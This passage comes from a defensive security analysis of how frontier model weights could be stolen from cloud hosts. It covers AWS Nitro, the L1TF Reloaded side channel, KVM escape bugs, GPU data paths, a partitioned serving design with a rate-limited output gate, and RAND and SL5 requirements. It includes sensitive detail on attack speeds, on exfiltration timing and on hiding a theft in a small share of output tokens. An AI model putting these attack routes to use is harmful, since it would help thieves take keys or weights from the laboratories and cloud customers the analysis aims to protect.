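Google therefore also deployed address space isolation on its processors that have the L1TF flaw. KVM normally runs with a restricted set of page tables that leaves out sensitive memory, so speculative reads can't reach it. When KVM needs that memory, it switches to a full set and only then applies the protections that slow the machine. This brings Google closer to AWS's approach on those machines, but someone must still decide correctly which data is sensitive. It is less clear how Google's newer machines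 would fare against the next flaw of this kind.

Google also paid the researchers $151,515. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Earn $150,000 for L1TF Exploit Leaking Data From Public Cloud* reports that this was the first time Google had paid the highest tier of its cloud reward programme.

AWS responded that its customers did not need to take any action. In *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded*, Saidi wrote that guest data on Nitro "is not at risk" from the attack. According to Security Boulevard's *A New Security Threat to Public Clouds From Old Vulnerabilities* (2025), AWS credited Nitro's architecture rather than patches, and said that it had sponsored some of the research. The sponsorship is a potential conflict of interest, but the researchers published their code, and both companies used it to reproduce the results.

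### What the AWS result leaves open

Saidi's statement is fair for this attack, but it doesn't establish that the hypervisor can never reach guest data. Hertogh and colleagues found that the host's record describing another guest was missing from the main memory map but still present in another part of the hypervisor's address space, and they eventually leaked it from there. They also found that guests' register contents weren't where KVM usually saves them. They didn't check every other place guest data might end up, such as the hypervisor's working memory or the buffers that carry data to and from devices. They urged Amazon to publish the details of what it unmaps.

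AWS's claim in its whitepaper of "natural immunity" to L1TF is too strong, because the processor flaw still let a guest read the host's own data. AWS regards this data as non-sensitive, but an attacker can use it to learn where things are in memory and so exploit another bug more easily.

L1TF affects only older Intel processors. Hertogh and colleagues estimated that these chips may be used in 4 of the 10 Intel-based general-purpose machine types at AWS and 4 of the 20 Intel-based types at Google. Neither company publishes how many of its servers have them. Researchers have since found comparable leaks within a core in newer processors, including one on AMD chips in 2025. The technique might also work on other providers' hypervisors, but the tests didn't include Azure.

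Unmapping doesn't stop attacks that don't read memory through the hypervisor. Zhao and colleagues attacked a program on Cloud Run by watching how it used the shared level 3 cache. Once they were on the same server, they recovered a median of 81% of the bits in a secret number used for digital signatures in about 19 seconds. This technique reveals which addresses a program uses, not what they contain, so it threatens poorly written encryption code much more than model weights.

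Unmapping also can't stop someone who takes full control of the hypervisor, because they could add the missing memory to its page tables. On Graviton5 servers, the Nitro Isolation Engine is meant to prevent this. Its proof probably doesn't cover timing, so protection against leaks through shared hardware still depends on design choices like unmapping.

### Weights are slow to steal and keys are fast

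If a secret contains $N$ bytes and the attacker reads $r$ bytes per second, reading it takes

$$t = \frac{N}{r}.$$

L1TF Reloaded reads about one byte per second. A terabyte of weights is $10^{12}$ bytes, so copying it would take over 31,000 years. Forty attacking guests on one server, each reading a different part, would still need almost 800 years.

Extracting a 32-byte decryption key at the same rate takes about half a minute, once the attacker has finished the set-up and knows where the key is. Errors would make this slower on Google's servers. The researchers needed about 24 minutes to extract the 256-byte web server key reliably there, which suggests about three minutes for 32 bytes. The search beforehand takes hours, so it affects the total time much more than the size of the key does.

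VMScape, another attack from 2025, leaks data faster. It reads the memory of QEMU on KVM hosts, at 32 bytes per second on AMD's Zen 4 processors, according to SecurityWeek. The researchers found and extracted their target secret within 1,092 seconds (about 18 minutes), but copying a terabyte at 32 bytes per second would still take about 1,000 years.

Keys are therefore a developer's main concern. In the attestation example, the guest holds the data key in memory while it decrypts the weights. A thief who read that key and obtained the encrypted file could decrypt the weights without reading them from memory. Storage credentials are also short, and could let a thief download the file at network speed. With an encrypted EBS volume, the data key stays on the Nitro Card, where an attack on the main processor's cache can't reach it. If a key does enter the guest, the developer can erase it as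 soon as the weights have loaded.

### Escapes through ordinary software bugs

An attacker who uses a software bug to take over the host has no such speed limit. On a standard KVM host, they can read guest memory directly and send it out over the network.

The public record for 2026 includes four such escapes from KVM guests. Security researcher Hyunwoo Kim found three of them and calls them the "KVM Escape Trilogy" in *Zapscape*.

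| Name | Where the flaw was | What the finder demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| ITScape | KVM's virtual interrupt controller on Arm | Escape from a guest to the host |
| Januscape | Old KVM code for translating guest memory addresses | Escape on Intel and AMD hosts |
| Zapscape | The same part of KVM, where it reclaims page tables | Commands with full privileges on the host |
| PwnEscape | Linux's networking code | Memory leak from a production host; full control of a host in the lab |

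The Hacker News (2026) describes ITScape as the first public escape from KVM on Arm processors. It exploited a race condition, a bug that appears only when two operations overlap in a particular way. This is relevant to Graviton5, which is also an Arm processor, because AWS's proof doesn't yet cover the isolation engine's own virtual interrupt controller. AWS wrote the engine separately in Rust, so it doesn't necessarily have the same bug. But ITScape shows that a mistake in this kind of component can give an attacker control of the whole host, which strengthens the case for extending the proof.

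The Januscape bug had been in Linux for 16 years. Most KVM machines skip the faulty code because it runs only for nested virtualization, where a customer runs further virtual machines inside a guest, according to SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*. A provider that doesn't offer this feature can avoid the bug without knowing about it, which is a good argument for the minimal approach of a separation kernel. Google paid $250,000 for the discovery, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* says that demonstration code was public but that nobody knew of any attacks using it.

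PwnEscape was a Linux kernel flaw outside KVM. According to Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape*, a guest could make the host change part of a network packet after checking it. The host then read beyond the end of the packet and sent back 32 bytes of its own memory. Paulos Yibelo, who found the flaw, later extended the attack to take full control of a host in his own lab. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* notes that he ran Firecracker, Amazon's open-source virtual machine monitor, without the "jailer" that normally restricts it.

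The flaw also affected the web-hosting company Vercel, which runs customers' code in a sandbox. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* explains that the sandbox uses KVM and Firecracker on bare-metal EC2 servers. AWS rents these servers without its own hypervisor, so Vercel's Linux system had to keep the guests apart. AWS said that its own EC2, Lambda and Fargate services were not affected. For EC2, this fits Nitro's design, since the Nitro hypervisor has no network stack that could contain such a bug. Nitro's network code runs on the cards, so a similar bug there would at first affect only the card.

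Other hypervisors have serious flaws too. In March 2025 Broadcom fixed bugs in its VMware ESXi hypervisor that let an administrator inside a guest run code on the host, and said it had information suggesting that attackers had already used them. Hertogh and colleagues cite a 2019 advisory that described how an attacker might combine L1TF with half-Spectre patterns in Xen.

The Russian article *Где остановится атака* ("Where the attack will stop", CNews, 2026) argues that buyers should ask what an attacker gains from a successful exploit rather than count published flaws, which doesn't rank these products well. By that test, PwnEscape was as damaging as a bug in KVM, because Linux's network code runs with the same full privileges as KVM. OpenHCL, protected KVM and AWS's isolation engine limit what a single bug exposes, which makes them an improvement on designs that rely on dom0 or Hyper-V's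 root partition.

### What AI systems change

Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud*, a French news report, says that Yibelo's team found PwnEscape in three days with an automated system that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cost them less than $700. People still chose where to look, tested the hypotheses and confirmed the results.

Even so, the cost is far below the $10,000 that RAND's SL2 allows for a single operation. The $700 excludes the researchers' pay and years of experience, and a complete attack takes more work than finding a bug. But for a host that runs Linux beneath its guests, it is no longer safe to assume that only a well-funded group would attempt a hypervisor escape.

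Calif's *MAD Bugs* series, in which a security company pairs frontier AI models with human experts, also published an escape from QEMU in April 2026. The security company XBOW used an AI system to find a flaw in a part of the Linux kernel that few people had examined, though it threatens containers (programs that share the host's kernel) rather than virtual machines. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports that 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities had been published in 2026 by October. A guest can't reach most of that code, so the figure overstates the danger to a cloud host, but it gives some idea how much maintenance a large kernel needs.

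Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted by SC Media, expects AI tools to expose more 10-to-15-year-old bugs over the next 12 to 18 months. He sells AI security services, but his prediction is plausible because people neglect old, rarely used code, and AI tools can read it with little effort.

Defenders can use the same tools, and a provider that can update its hosts quickly benefits most. Linux's developers accepted a fix for PwnEscape on 8 October, but iTnews reports that SUSE and Ubuntu were still preparing some of their fixes at the end of the month. During the delay, attackers can study the public fix to learn how the bug works. This favours AWS's live updates over a certified kernel's slow re-evaluation, although a very small kernel should need fewer fixes.

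### Nitro's short public record

Public information about Nitro consists of AWS's descriptions of its design, occasional security bulletins and a small amount of outside research. The bulletins usually reveal little. For example, AWS's *L1 Terminal Fault Speculative Execution Issue* (2018) states that AWS had updated all EC2 hosts with new protections and that customers didn't need to do anything to the infrastructure. Customers can learn from this that AWS responded, but not how exposed the hosts had been.

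Nitro has far fewer published flaws than Linux. It probably does have fewer flaws, because its hypervisor does far less, but outsiders can't read its code, so some flaws may go unfound or unpublished. Suppose two hypervisors each contain ten serious flaws. Thousands of people study the open one and publish six. A few people probe the closed one from a rented virtual machine and find one, which the provider fixes overnight without announcing it. The public record would then list six flaws for the open hypervisor and none for the closed one.

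Nitro's hypervisor also descends from KVM. When someone publishes an old KVM flaw, AWS can check whether its version kept the affected code, but customers can't. In a rare exception, L1TF Reloaded showed that Nitro's version had kept the flawed code.

That attack's failure to reach guest data is much better evidence for Nitro than a short list of published flaws. Skilled researchers had a working way to read the host's memory and a strong reason to go further, and AWS's design stopped them. But this was only one attack on one older type of server. The lack of any known theft from a Nitro guest is weaker evidence, because the researchers ran their attack on AWS and Google servers over several months without triggering an alarm at either company.

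## Whether the isolation reaches the hosts that run frontier models

L1TF Reloaded attacked Nitro on C5 servers, and AWS first shipped the Nitro Isolation Engine on M9g machines. Neither has an accelerator, so a developer wouldn't normally serve a frontier model from either. Frontier models run on servers with NVIDIA GPUs or AWS's own Trainium chips. AWS's chief executive said in December 2026 that the company would deploy two million more NVIDIA GPUs over the next two years, and Haranas quotes him giving Nitro's security as a reason to run them on AWS. SiliconANGLE (2025) lists Anthropic as a Trainium customer.

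### Following the weights through a server

AWS's *Specifications for Amazon EC2 accelerated computing instances* describes a machine type called P6-B300, with 4,096 GiB of main memory and eight NVIDIA GPUs that have 2,148 GiB between them. A one-terabyte model fits in the GPUs' memory and leaves more than half of it free for users' conversations. The weights get there, and sometimes travel further, by this route:

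1. **Storage.** The weights start as a file on an encrypted EBS volume. A Nitro Card decrypts each block as the guest reads it. At this machine's top EBS speed of 100 gigabits per second, loading the file takes about 80 seconds. Nitro controls this step.
2. **Guest memory.** The readable weights arrive in main memory. The hypervisor's stage-two page tables keep other guests out, so Nitro controls this step too.
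3. **The connection to the accelerator.** AWS gives guests direct, pass-through access to GPUs and other accelerators. The hypervisor decides which guest gets which GPU, and an IOMMU has to confine the GPU to that guest's memory. After that, the guest's driver exchanges data with the GPU without going through the hypervisor.
4. **Accelerator memory.** The GPU's own hardware and firmware, together with the guest's driver, control access here. The stage-two tables don't divide up memory inside a GPU. Something also has to clear that memory before the next customer gets the GPU, and a mistake there could hand over part of a model even if the hypervisor worked perfectly.
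5. **Links between accelerators.** Each chip holds a share of the model, and the chips constantly exchange intermediate results over NVIDIA's NVLink or AWS's NeuronLink. These links bypass the Nitro Cards.
6. **Links between servers.** A model that is too large for one server spreads over several. They communicate through Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), AWS's network for clusters. EFA runs on Nitro, which encrypts all of its traffic, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances and UltraServers*.

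Once the model has loaded, the guest can erase its copy in main memory. The weights then stay mostly in the accelerators, where Nitro has the least direct control. Nitro still matters there, because an attacker who took over the hypervisor could probably give themselves access to the GPU and read its memory. But even a perfect hypervisor would not protect the weights from a flaw in the accelerator's firmware.

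AWS has recognised this gap since at least April 2024. AWSInsider's *How Nitro System Became the Key to AWS' AI Security Efforts* reports that AWS set a goal that month of encrypting every externally accessible link between the devices in its AI servers. It planned an "end-to-end encrypted flow" for NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and for Trainium2. AWS's current specifications list "encryption in transit" for both, but AWS uses that term for network traffic between machines, so the specifications don't show whether traffic on NVLink and NeuronLink is encrypted.

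The links also make it less useful to protect each server on its own. AWS describes a Trainium3 system in which switches connect 36 servers, each with four chips, into a single group of 144 chips. A developer who uses the whole group for one model has to trust everything that can reach those switches.

### Which protections AWS offers on these machines

The main instance types differ more than AWS's general statements about Nitro suggest. The table uses AWS's specifications as of October 2026. EC2 instance attestation, which provides evidence signed by AWS of the software a guest started with, requires NitroTPM.

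| Machine type | Accelerators | Main processor | NitroTPM | Can start an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P4d | 8 NVIDIA A100 | Intel | No | Yes |
| P5 | 1 or 8 NVIDIA H100 | AMD | Yes | Yes |
| P6-B200 | 8 NVIDIA B200 | Intel | Yes | No |
| P6-B300 | 8 NVIDIA B300 | Intel | Yes | Yes |
| P6e-GB200 | 4 NVIDIA B200 | NVIDIA Grace | Yes | Yes |
| Trn1 | 1 or 16 Trainium | Intel | No | No |
| Trn2 | 1 or 16 Trainium2 | Intel | Only with 16 chips | Yes |

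A developer can therefore use attestation on most of the machines that are large and recent enough for a frontier model. AWS doesn't offer AMD's SEV-SNP on any accelerated instance type, even those with AMD processors, and it doesn't list Intel's TDX among its security features. The benchmark in an earlier section showed that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs can work with TDX to keep the host's software out, but AWS doesn't list that combination.

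A guest on a P6-B300 server can start an enclave, as the last column of the table shows, but the enclave can't use the GPUs directly. AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?* describes an enclave as processor cores and memory set aside from the parent guest, with a local socket to the parent as its only connection. An enclave could hold the key and decrypt the weights, but to get them into the GPUs it would have to pass the decrypted weights to the parent, and the enclave is supposed to keep the parent from reading them.

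AWS considered giving enclaves the GPUs, storage and networking that customers wanted for AI work, but decided against it because such an enclave would start to look like an ordinary guest. It brought the enclave's attestation to ordinary guests instead. William Yap, the product manager for this area, explained the decision in a talk, and Kazuya published a machine-made transcript of it in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Yap pointed out that the accelerator sits inside the guest's protected boundary, but he didn't explain whether the measurements include the accelerator's own firmware.

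The drawback of this choice is that a guest is much larger than an enclave and has a network connection. Yap advised customers to replace login software in the image with a few authenticated and logged commands, install only what the work needs, add a firewall, and make the file systems read-only. AWS makes customers responsible for configuring the image, so two developers can both have valid attestation but very different levels of protection.

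### Does the verified engine run on any accelerator host?

No public evidence shows that the isolation reaches the hosts that run frontier models. The engine runs only on Graviton5 machines, which AWS says included the M9g, C9g and R9g families by August 2026. Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* lists six more Graviton5 types from December, for work such as chip design and large databases, and none has an accelerator. The only Graviton host in AWS's list of accelerated types is G5g, which has a Graviton2 processor and small GPUs.

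That list leaves out Trainium3, the most likely exception. 3DTested says the newer Trainium3 system has a Graviton host but doesn't name the generation. AWS's figures for the system work out to 64 virtual processors for each of its 36 servers, whereas Graviton5 has 192 cores. This suggests the host is an older Graviton, although AWS could be using a smaller version of Graviton5.

This may change with Trainium4, which Amazon is designing to share racks with Graviton processors. Hardwareluxx expects the first systems in the second half of 2027. Even on those systems, the current proof wouldn't cover access to the accelerator, because a guest reaches it as a PCI device and AWS hasn't yet proved the engine's PCI code.

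### Renting the whole server

A laboratory that rents a whole server shares it with no other customers. The two P6 instance types with eight GPUs come in only one size, so a customer who rents one gets all eight. AWS also sells a P5 instance with a single H100, and a customer who rents that one presumably shares the server with others.

Much of the dispute over separation kernels and hypervisors matters less when the laboratory's guest is the only one on the host. A proof that guests can't read each other's memory then adds little, because an attacker who breaks out finds no other customer's data and already had the weights.

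However, AWS offers none of the large GPU or Trainium types as bare metal, so its hypervisor still runs underneath and has to be trustworthy with respect to AWS's own staff and updates. A guest can also be exposed to other customers through the links between servers. A P6e-GB200 guest has four GPUs, but NVIDIA designed the GB200 system to connect 72, so a laboratory that rents only part of a rack should ask who controls the rest.

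The laboratory's smaller machines may still share hardware with other customers. The service that releases keys, the login server and the software that deploys new models don't need accelerators, so they can run on Graviton5, which has the verified engine. An attacker who takes over one of them may be able to obtain the weights without touching a GPU server, so the engine can help protect the weights even though GPU hosts lack it.

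### When the serving software is the way in

The software that serves a model accepts input from anyone with an account. It parses requests, decodes images and documents, converts text to tokens and schedules work on the accelerators. A bug in any of these steps might let an attacker run their own code inside the guest. In August 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed a chain of flaws that let a remote attacker without a login take over NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, which is widely used to serve models.

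If this happens in a guest that also holds the weights, the attacker can read them with the guest's own permissions, which the page tables allow. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor decrypts the memory for the attacker because the request comes from inside the guest. An EAL7 separation kernel would still behave as its proof requires, because no information has crossed between partitions.

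So protection against this attack depends on whether the developer has put a boundary between the code that handles strangers' input and the memory that holds the weights, not on the choice of hypervisor.

### A one-terabyte model in one guest and in four

Consider a laboratory that serves a one-terabyte model from 20 rented P6-B300 servers, each with a complete copy.

In the simplest arrangement, one guest on each server receives requests from the internet, obtains the data key, decrypts the weights, runs the model and sends back the answers. An attacker who takes over the request-handling code can also read the GPUs' memory through the driver. This machine type supports 6,400 gigabits per second of network traffic, so in principle the server could send out a terabyte of weights in 1.25 seconds. An external connection would be slower, but even at 10 gigabits per second the theft would take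 about 13 minutes.

The laboratory could instead divide the work into four partitions:

- **Request handling** runs on separate small servers. It checks accounts, parses requests and turns text into tokens. It has neither the weights nor the key.
- **Inference** runs on the GPU servers, with no route to the internet. It accepts only lists of token numbers in a fixed format and returns the same.
- **Key release** runs on another machine. It checks a GPU server's attestation when the server starts, releases the key once, and has no contact with users' requests. The GPU server erases the key after loading the weights.
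- **Outbound traffic** passes through a gate that admits only token numbers and limits their rate. All output from the GPU servers has to go through this gate.

Now the same bug in the parsing code gives the attacker the users' conversations, which is serious, but not the weights. To get the weights, the attacker also needs a flaw in the inference software that token numbers alone can trigger. That software is still complicated, but it has a far smaller attack surface than a program that decodes images and documents.

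Suppose the attacker finds one anyway and controls every GPU server. The gate then limits how fast they can get the weights out. If $W$ is the size of the model in bits, $n$ the number of servers, $r$ the tokens each server may send per second and $b$ the bits in a token number, the theft takes

$$t = \frac{W}{n\,r\,b}.$$

If a server sends 50,000 tokens per second from a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, each token carries 18 bits, so the server can send 900,000 bits per second and would take 103 days to send a terabyte. Its users would receive nonsense throughout, because the attacker would be using every token to carry weights. Twenty servers, each sending a different part, would need only about five days. Compressing the weights from 16 bits per parameter to four, with some loss of quality, would cut that to a little more than a day.

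The attacker could hide the theft by using only 1% of the tokens, but extracting the uncompressed weights would then take about 17 months. The gate therefore works best with monitoring that would detect a server sending nonsense, and with a limit on the whole cluster instead of on each server. It can't protect the key, because a 256-bit key fits in 15 tokens. The laboratory therefore has to erase the key as planned and keep the encrypted file out of the attacker's reach.

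Routine maintenance can also undo the arrangement. Engineers want logs, performance data and copies of memory after a crash, and a copy of memory from a GPU server may contain model weights. If these files leave by another route, an attacker can use that route too.

AWS customers can build most of this today. The weakest part is the gate, because on AWS it would be software in a guest, with network rules that anyone holding the right AWS credentials can change. The laboratory can't install a physical device in AWS's building to enforce the limit, but in its own building it could use a certified separation kernel.

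### What each design would stop

The table shows how each of the four designs fares against the four attackers from the first section. A single guest is assumed to hold both the serving software and the weights, except where a split is noted.

| Attacker | Nitro | Nitro with the verified engine | Confidential virtual machine | Certified separation kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rents a guest on the same server | Probably stopped; L1TF Reloaded got no guest data | Stronger, but device code is unproved and timing probably isn't covered | Needs an unpatched flaw; side channels remain | Strong if the partitions' software doesn't leak on purpose |
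| Works for the provider | Stops one person acting alone; doesn't stop a malicious signed update | Same as Nitro | Stops the provider's software unless it exploits a flaw | No provider to trust if the developer owns the machine |
| Takes over the serving guest | Not stopped; a split helps | Not stopped; a split helps, with a proved memory boundary if parts share a server | Not stopped; a split helps | Not stopped; a split helps most, because the flows are fixed |
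| Has physical access | Encrypted disks; otherwise depends on AWS's guards | Same as Nitro | Cheap memory attacks can defeat it | Depends on the developer's guards |
| **Available on AWS's large accelerator hosts today?** | **Yes** | **No public evidence** | **No** | **No** |

A developer who wants to lock out the provider's software has hardware to choose from, but none of it is on AWS's current list. For now, a laboratory that rents large GPU servers from AWS has to choose between plain Nitro and Nitro with attestation.

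### What RAND and the SL5 Task Force ask of hosts

RAND's 2024 report recommends using confidential computing to protect model weights during use and hardening the interfaces to the model. From SL4 upwards, RAND rules out software assurances and general-purpose hardware at critical points, so an ordinary hypervisor can be one layer of an SL4 host's protection, but the other layers cannot depend on it.

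For SL5, RAND wants new hardware that would hold the weights and offer only an inference interface, much as a hardware security module holds a key that others can use but not extract. The GPU partition in the worked example imitates such a device in software. RAND also wants completely isolated networks for training and research.

The SL5 Task Force's preliminary draft of 2026 is more explicit about the host. Besides physical bandwidth limits, Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that protect the weights even on a compromised host, so a hypervisor could fail completely without exposing the model. The accelerator has to provide this protection, so better code or a formal proof would not enable a commercial hypervisor to meet the requirement.

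Neither RAND nor the Task Force accepts a commercial hypervisor as sufficient for the highest security level. Their requirements don't rule out renting servers, but the provider would have to supply special accelerators and physical limits on traffic, and let someone verify both.

### What AWS and the laboratories say

AWS gives three principles for AI infrastructure: the operator must be unable to access customers' data, including model weights; customers must be able to keep that data from their own staff; and communication between accelerators must be protected. AWS regards Nitro as meeting the first. Wilson states in his June 2026 slides that Nitro enforces confidentiality across AI accelerators "by design" and that inference must not expose weights to operators.

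These principles overlap with RAND's demands but don't go as far. They don't cover an attacker who enters through the serving software. AWS's promise about operators also depends on its own software and procedures, which RAND wouldn't accept as the critical protection at SL4. The principles don't refer to RAND's levels either, so a customer can't read them as a claim to meet SL4 or SL5.

In May 2024, OpenAI called for accelerators whose identity can be verified and for weights to stay encrypted until an approved GPU loads them. It also asked for isolation strong enough to withstand the infrastructure provider's technical and operational weaknesses. That is closer to the confidential computing position than to AWS's. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it described limits on outbound traffic from the systems that hold its weights, similar to the gate in the example.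 Anthropic's policy at the time didn't aim to stop state programmes that target the company specifically. Neither company presented a provider's hypervisor as enough protection against the most capable states.

Both nevertheless use commercial clouds. Anthropic uses AWS's Trainium chips, and クラウド Watch's *AWSがAIエージェント基盤を6層で強化へ、OpenAI「GPT-6 Cyber」のBedrock提供も発表* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber is coming to Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models. Its name suggests a model that OpenAI would particularly want to keep from attackers. These decisions suggest that the laboratories find the risk acceptable in exchange for computing power and customers. But a laboratory short of accelerators may have no better option, so its use of a commercial cloud isn't evidence that the hosts could resist a top-priority state operation.

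### Adequate for now, or a distraction?

The evidence can be read in Nitro's favour, since most attackers are not leading intelligence services. A laboratory that rents whole servers, builds an image without logins, ties the decryption key to attestation and separates request handling from inference has addressed the threats from other tenants, a careless administrator and an AWS employee acting alone. It can do this now, without special hardware, on the machines that frontier models need. On this reading, waiting for an evaluated kernel or a better accelerator would leave the weights less safe in the meantime.

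The opposing view is that the hypervisor has received far too much attention. AWS has put great effort into proving that guests can't interfere with each other, but a laboratory that uses a whole server shares it with no other guest, and the engine isn't known to run on such servers anyway. The weights are held in accelerator memory, behind firmware that few outsiders have examined, and untrusted users reach them through serving software that changes every few weeks. On this view, the same effort would protect models better if it went into encrypted links between accelerators, attestation of accelerator firmware, and an inference interface small enough to verify.

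The favourable reading holds up well against criminals and individual insiders, but only if the laboratory splits its serving system across separate guests. If everything runs in one guest, even a moderately skilled attacker who finds a bug in the request parser can take the model, and Nitro's strengths do not help. Against a leading state, the critics have the better argument about where to invest next. Calling the verified engine a "distraction" is still too harsh, because it can protect the machines that release keys and handle requests, and proving its device code would be a necessary step towards using it on an accelerator host.
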